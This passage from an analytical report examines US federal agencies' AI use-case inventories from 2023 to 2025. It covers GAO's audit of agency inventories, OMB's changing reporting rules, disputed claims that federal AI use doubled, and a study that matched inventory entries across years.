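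Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wanted to know how agencies decided what to include, especially when other sources suggested they were using AI in ways they had not listed. Christie Lawrence, who co-wrote the Stanford study, told FedScoop that more of the large agencies with known AI uses had published inventories since the study came out, but that some still left out required details.

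Months before State's deletions, Lawrence also asked agencies to keep old inventories online so that the public could follow trends. If State had kept dated copies of its earlier lists online, it could have removed the nine entries from its current list without hiding anything.

Other requests concerned what an entry should contain. Frank Torres of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, called the inventories "a step" and wanted them to explain how an agency had tested a system and why it had chosen that technology for the job. Winters asked for a contractor's name or a contract number, which the consolidated file lacked, so that people could trace the money as well as the software. Anna Blue of the Responsible AI Institute wanted agencies to name everyone who had worked on a project and to give the public a way to ask for more information.

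These requests would add work for the officials filling in the forms, many of whom were already skipping questions. Fuller entries also wouldn't address the uses that agencies never listed. Winters's complaint about enforcement is more relevant to those omissions than a longer questionnaire.

OMB's view that agencies were responsible for accuracy is a fair response to criticism of the ChatGPT entry or the omission of the SBA's loan tool, because OMB could hardly know every system in every office. But it does not adequately explain why the consolidated file lacked 20 or more uses that agencies had already published.

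## What auditors and later inventories showed about the 2023 list

GAO published its audit of federal AI inventories on December 12, 2023, two months after the consolidated file appeared on AI.gov. GAO examined agencies' fiscal year 2022 lists rather than the consolidated file. Agencies had sent those lists to OMB in the first round of reporting.

FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports* noted that NASA had 375 public uses by GAO's count and 33 in the White House file. These figures count different lists, so the gap does not mean that the White House omitted nine-tenths of NASA's AI uses.

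### GAO's audit of the first round

GAO reviewed 23 large civilian agencies. Its auditors compared the agencies' inventories with the CIO Council's 2021 instructions, ran electronic tests for errors and got written answers from officials. Twenty agencies had submitted inventories, which listed 1,241 AI uses in total. The other three reported that they had none.

Agencies had made 888 of the uses public. GAO counted the other 353 as undisclosed, but not all of them were secret, because GAO included any use for which an agency left the question about release blank. Under this rule, none of Energy's 117 uses counted as public, although GAO also lists Energy among the agencies that had published an inventory.

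Fewer than one in five uses (228) were in production. Agencies described 516 as planned, gave no stage for 346, and wrote in a stage that was not on the template for the other 151.

GAO found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 inventories:

| Problem | Extent |
|---|---|
| Required answers missing | 13 agencies |
| Stage not among the template's choices | 9 agencies, 151 uses |
| Research uses wrongly included | 9 agencies, 277 uses |
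| Entries later found not to be AI | 2 agencies, including 15 uses at State |
| Duplicate entries | 4 agencies |

Five agencies passed GAO's review: the Social Security Administration, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management, and the Departments of Justice and Education. Together they reported 19 uses, and no agency with more than six passed. GAO checked whether agencies had properly described the uses they reported, not whether they had reported them all. Justice, which passed with four uses, listed 240 two years later.

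The agencies' explanations were mostly mundane. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) blamed a staff oversight for its research entries. The State Department said it had included research projects because it expected them to be used eventually. Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a stage and told GAO that none of the template's choices fit. GAO replied that the instructions required a choice from the list and provided a separate column for comments. Veterans Affairs had a point about the template, but use cases are hard to count by stage when agencies write their own answers.

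Veterans Affairs persuaded GAO to drop its finding that the department had wrongly included research. The department argued that the CIO Council's guidance allowed some research uses, and GAO conceded that agencies could list research that had produced "an agency product", even a research paper. The same exception might cover some of the 277 entries at the other agencies, so that count may be too high.

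GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. Ten agreed, NASA partly agreed, and Labor, State, Treasury and USAID took no position. NASA said that it relied on its AI practitioners "to report faithfully on their activities" and that some of the required information might not exist.

### Which findings apply to 2023

The clearest link between the audit and the 2023 round is at Homeland Security. In March 2024 the department sent GAO its 2023 inventory as evidence that it had fixed the problems, but GAO found that gaps remained.

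Agencies were supposed to have a plan for updating their inventories and for fixing or retiring AI that violated the 2020 order's principles. The December audit found that in September 2023, when the White House was finishing its file, eight of the 20 agencies with inventories had no such plan. These included HHS, one of the two largest contributors to the 2023 file.

Most of the faults GAO found in the first round probably recurred in the second, which also had missing stages, duplicates and at least one tool that its own staff did not consider AI. As of July 2025, nine agencies had yet to carry out GAO's 2023 recommendations on their inventories.

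The first round's share of planned uses, 42 percent, is not a reliable estimate for the 710 entries in the 2023 file, because the mix of agencies changed. NASA and Commerce supplied more than half of the uses in the first round, but NASA had under 5 percent of the entries in 2023.

The form had also changed. According to a footnote in GAO's audit, the 2023 instructions asked when work on a use began, when the agency put it into operation, where applicable, and whether the use was consistent with the 2020 order. The ten columns of the public file included none of this information. The dates could have shown which uses were running even where the stage was blank, and the order had created the inventories to check for consistency with it.

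### The 2024 rules

OMB released draft rules for the next round of inventories in March 2024. Agencies would enter each use in a standard online form and post their public lists in a machine-readable format. "We're not going to get it right the first time," Drew Myklegard, the deputy federal chief information officer, said in FedScoop's *White House hopeful ‘more maturity’ of data collection will improve AI inventories* (2024).

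The final version, OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), came out on August 14. It resolved several of the ambiguities that had troubled the 2023 round:

- **Retired uses.** Agencies had to mark them as no longer in use instead of deleting them, although the exception for entries outside the criteria leaves some room for deletions like State's.
- **Planned uses.** A use counted as planned once an agency had committed money or staff to it or approved a formal plan.
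- **The definition of AI.** Systems that only follow rules written by people were out. Simplicity was no longer a reason to leave a system off.
- **Research.** Agencies had to list a research use only if it significantly influenced decisions about individuals or had an approved agreement to move into operations.
- **Withholding.** An agency could not withhold a use merely because the public never dealt with it, or to avoid embarrassment. If only some details were sensitive, it had to publish the rest.

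When in doubt, agencies were to "err on the side of inclusion".

Agencies also had to label uses as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. Roughly, the first three labels covered AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions that significantly affected people's rights, access to critical services or safety. Agencies had to answer further questions about testing, monitoring and appeals for these uses, and to stop using any of these systems that lacked the required safeguards by December 1, 2024, unless they had an extension or a waiver. The public file grew from ten columns to 62, although many questions applied only to rights- or safety-impacting uses or to those in later stages.

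The labels were a large improvement on the 2023 list, which treated AI uses for soil moisture and disability benefits alike, but agencies seem to have applied them unevenly. Veterans Affairs labeled 145 of its 229 uses and Justice 124 of 240, while HHS labeled 4 of 271. Some difference is expected, since hospitals and prisons raise more questions of rights and safety than grant offices do, but four is surprisingly low for a department whose work includes health care.

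### Did federal AI use double?

Clare Martorana (2025), then federal chief information officer, wrote in the post *AI in Action* that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use" in a year. The number of listed uses did more than double, but it is harder to determine how much AI use itself grew.

| Comparison | 2023 | 2024 inventory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, first release (December 2024) | 710 | 1,757 | 2.5 |
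| All agencies, updated release (January 2025) | 710 | 2,133 | 3.0 |
| GAO's 11 agencies | 571 | 1,110 | 1.9 |
| All other agencies (January 2025) | 139 | 1,023 | 7.4 |

The December and January totals belong to the same annual inventory. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* reported the December total, from 37 agencies, and the Office of Management and Budget repository gives the January total, from 41. The January total is a fifth higher, but the government's use of AI did not grow by that much in five weeks.

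Most of the difference probably came from the Justice Department, which runs the FBI and the federal prisons. Rights- or safety-impacting uses rose from 227 to 351 between the two releases, and the increase of 124 exactly matches the number Justice labeled. Martorana's post also named the four departments with the most uses but left out Justice, whose 240 would have put it second. The total behind the "more than doubled" claim therefore almost certainly excluded Justice's uses.

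GAO's comparison is better because it holds the set of agencies fixed, and by that measure the number of uses nearly doubled. More than 60 percent of the overall increase came from agencies outside that set, some of which had not previously had to report. The 2020 order exempted independent regulators, but the 2024 guidance used the 2022 statute's definition of "agency", which includes them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Federal Reserve Board and the Securities and Exchange Commission together listed 133 uses.

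Even GAO's comparison does not correct for changes in the rules. The totals rose partly because agencies kept retired uses on the list and because the 2024 guidance dropped the old exclusion for AI in common commercial products. The stricter rule on withholding probably added entries too. The National Science Foundation had kept all its first-round uses off the public list because they were internal, but it published 16 uses in 2024. The research rule lowered the totals.

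There is good evidence that some of the growth was real. Generative AI uses at the 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282, which accounts for nearly half of the agencies' total increase, and offices had only recently become able to buy the technology. But 159 of the 282 were still at the idea, purchase or early development stage. Brookings attributes the growth partly to clearer guidance and partly to real expansion, which seems right. The inventories show that agencies listed more than twice as many uses, but not how much of the increase came from each cause.

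### Research and the 2023 ranking

Energy and NASA told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because the new guidance clarified what counted as research. The table below compares selected agencies across three rounds, using figures from GAO, Alder and Heilweil, and OMB. The first column includes uses that agencies did not make public.

| Agency | Fiscal year 2022 | 2023 file | 2024 inventory (January 2025) |
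|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 390 | 33 | 18 |
| Energy | 117 | More than 150 | 79 |
| HHS | 87 | More than 150 | 271 |
| State | 71 | 31 | 51 |
| General Services Administration | 18 | 0 | 24 |
| National Science Foundation | 6 | 0 | 16 |

NASA's drop of nine-tenths in a year, and the General Services Administration's absence in 2023 and later return, mostly reflect changes in reporting rather than in AI use. Excluding research uses, as GAO counted them, cannot alone explain NASA's first drop, because its public total fell by 342 and GAO found only 277 research uses across all nine agencies. NASA may have interpreted the research exclusion more broadly than GAO did, or removed entries for other reasons.

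According to FedScoop, the Department of Energy credited better guidance for its larger and more accurate inventory in the second round. A year later, it told GAO that clearer guidance had made its list shorter. Both accounts can be true because they concern different guidance documents, but that would mean Energy's place near the top of the 2023 list depended on instructions used for only one round. Energy ranked eighth in the 2024 inventory.

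The 2023 ranking is therefore a poor guide to which agencies used the most AI. HHS would probably still rank high under the later rules, since its total rose by 66 percent in 2024. A large part of Energy's 2023 count may have been research that the 2024 guidance excluded.

### Following entries from year to year

If the 2023 entries described real systems, many of them should appear again in the 2024 inventory. In a November 2026 study, Das and colleagues looked for these entries, mainly by name and description because the 2024 public file had no ID column.

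The study compared entries only within the same agency. A program first linked entries with identical titles, or with long titles that differed only by extra words at the end of one. This produced 212 pairs for 2023 and 2024. The program then scored the similarity of each possible pair of remaining entries, weighting the title at 72 percent, the description at 20 percent and the bureau at 8 percent. An algorithm chose the best set of one-to-one pairs, and the study's first author reviewed the 44 that scored high enough.

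He accepted 42 pairs, rejected one and left one undecided. In the undecided pair, the "NIH Grants Virtual Assistant" from 2023 and the "NBS Virtual Assistant" from 2024 could be the same chatbot under a new name or two different chatbots.

Between the 2023 and 2024 lists there were 254 linked pairs, or about 36 percent of the 2023 entries. By comparison, Das and colleagues linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, about 62 percent of the 2024 entries, so the 2023 list was evidently harder to link to the following year's.

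Agencies did not necessarily end the other 456 uses. An agency may have renamed a use, moved it to another bureau or merged it with others. If an agency split one entry into three, the one-to-one rule allowed the original to be linked to at most one of them. The Department of Energy could also have kept running a research model that it no longer had to list.

The study contains some evidence that uses went missing from the year-to-year matches without ending. Das and colleagues also matched the 2023 list directly with the 2025 list and found 227 pairs, but they could follow only 150 uses through all three lists. About 80 of the direct pairs lack a complete chain of matches through 2024. Some of these uses may have dropped off the 2024 list and returned in 2025, while others were probably listed in 2024 under a title the matching program didn't recognize. A few pairs may be false matches,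 since no benchmark exists for checking this kind of matching.

Of the 543 linked uses that agencies had not yet deployed or piloted in 2024, 75 were in operation by 2025 and 128 had been retired. If plans fared similarly after 2023, many of the planned systems among the 710 never went into service.

### What the 2025 list fixed

The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries and 36 columns. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase at 105 percent, but that figure is based on the incomplete December 2024 total. The increase over the fuller 2024 total of 2,133 is 69 percent, close to the "nearly 70%" that FedScoop reported.

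OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) changed the scope again by moving off-the-shelf commercial AI into a separate report, in which agencies state whether they use such products for each of 20 common tasks. The main list grew even though agencies no longer had to enter these uses one by one.

Some faults of the 2023 inventory are largely gone from later ones. The share of entries that name a technique rose from 44.4 percent to 99.3 percent after OMB replaced the open text box with a fixed list. Agencies now choose a development stage from set options, and the file has columns for a vendor's name and a contact address.

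Tracking remains difficult. Das and colleagues found 704 entries without an ID in 2025, and the other IDs followed different formats. Agencies also still skip required questions, especially those about risk. According to Brookings, more than 85 percent of the deployed uses in the new "high-impact" category, which replaced the rights and safety labels, lacked some required information about safeguards. Veterans Affairs accounted for most of the blank answers about potential harms. It later completed its risk-management answers for most uses and moved the rest into categories that did not require them, but the consolidated file available in April 2026 still showed only the blanks.
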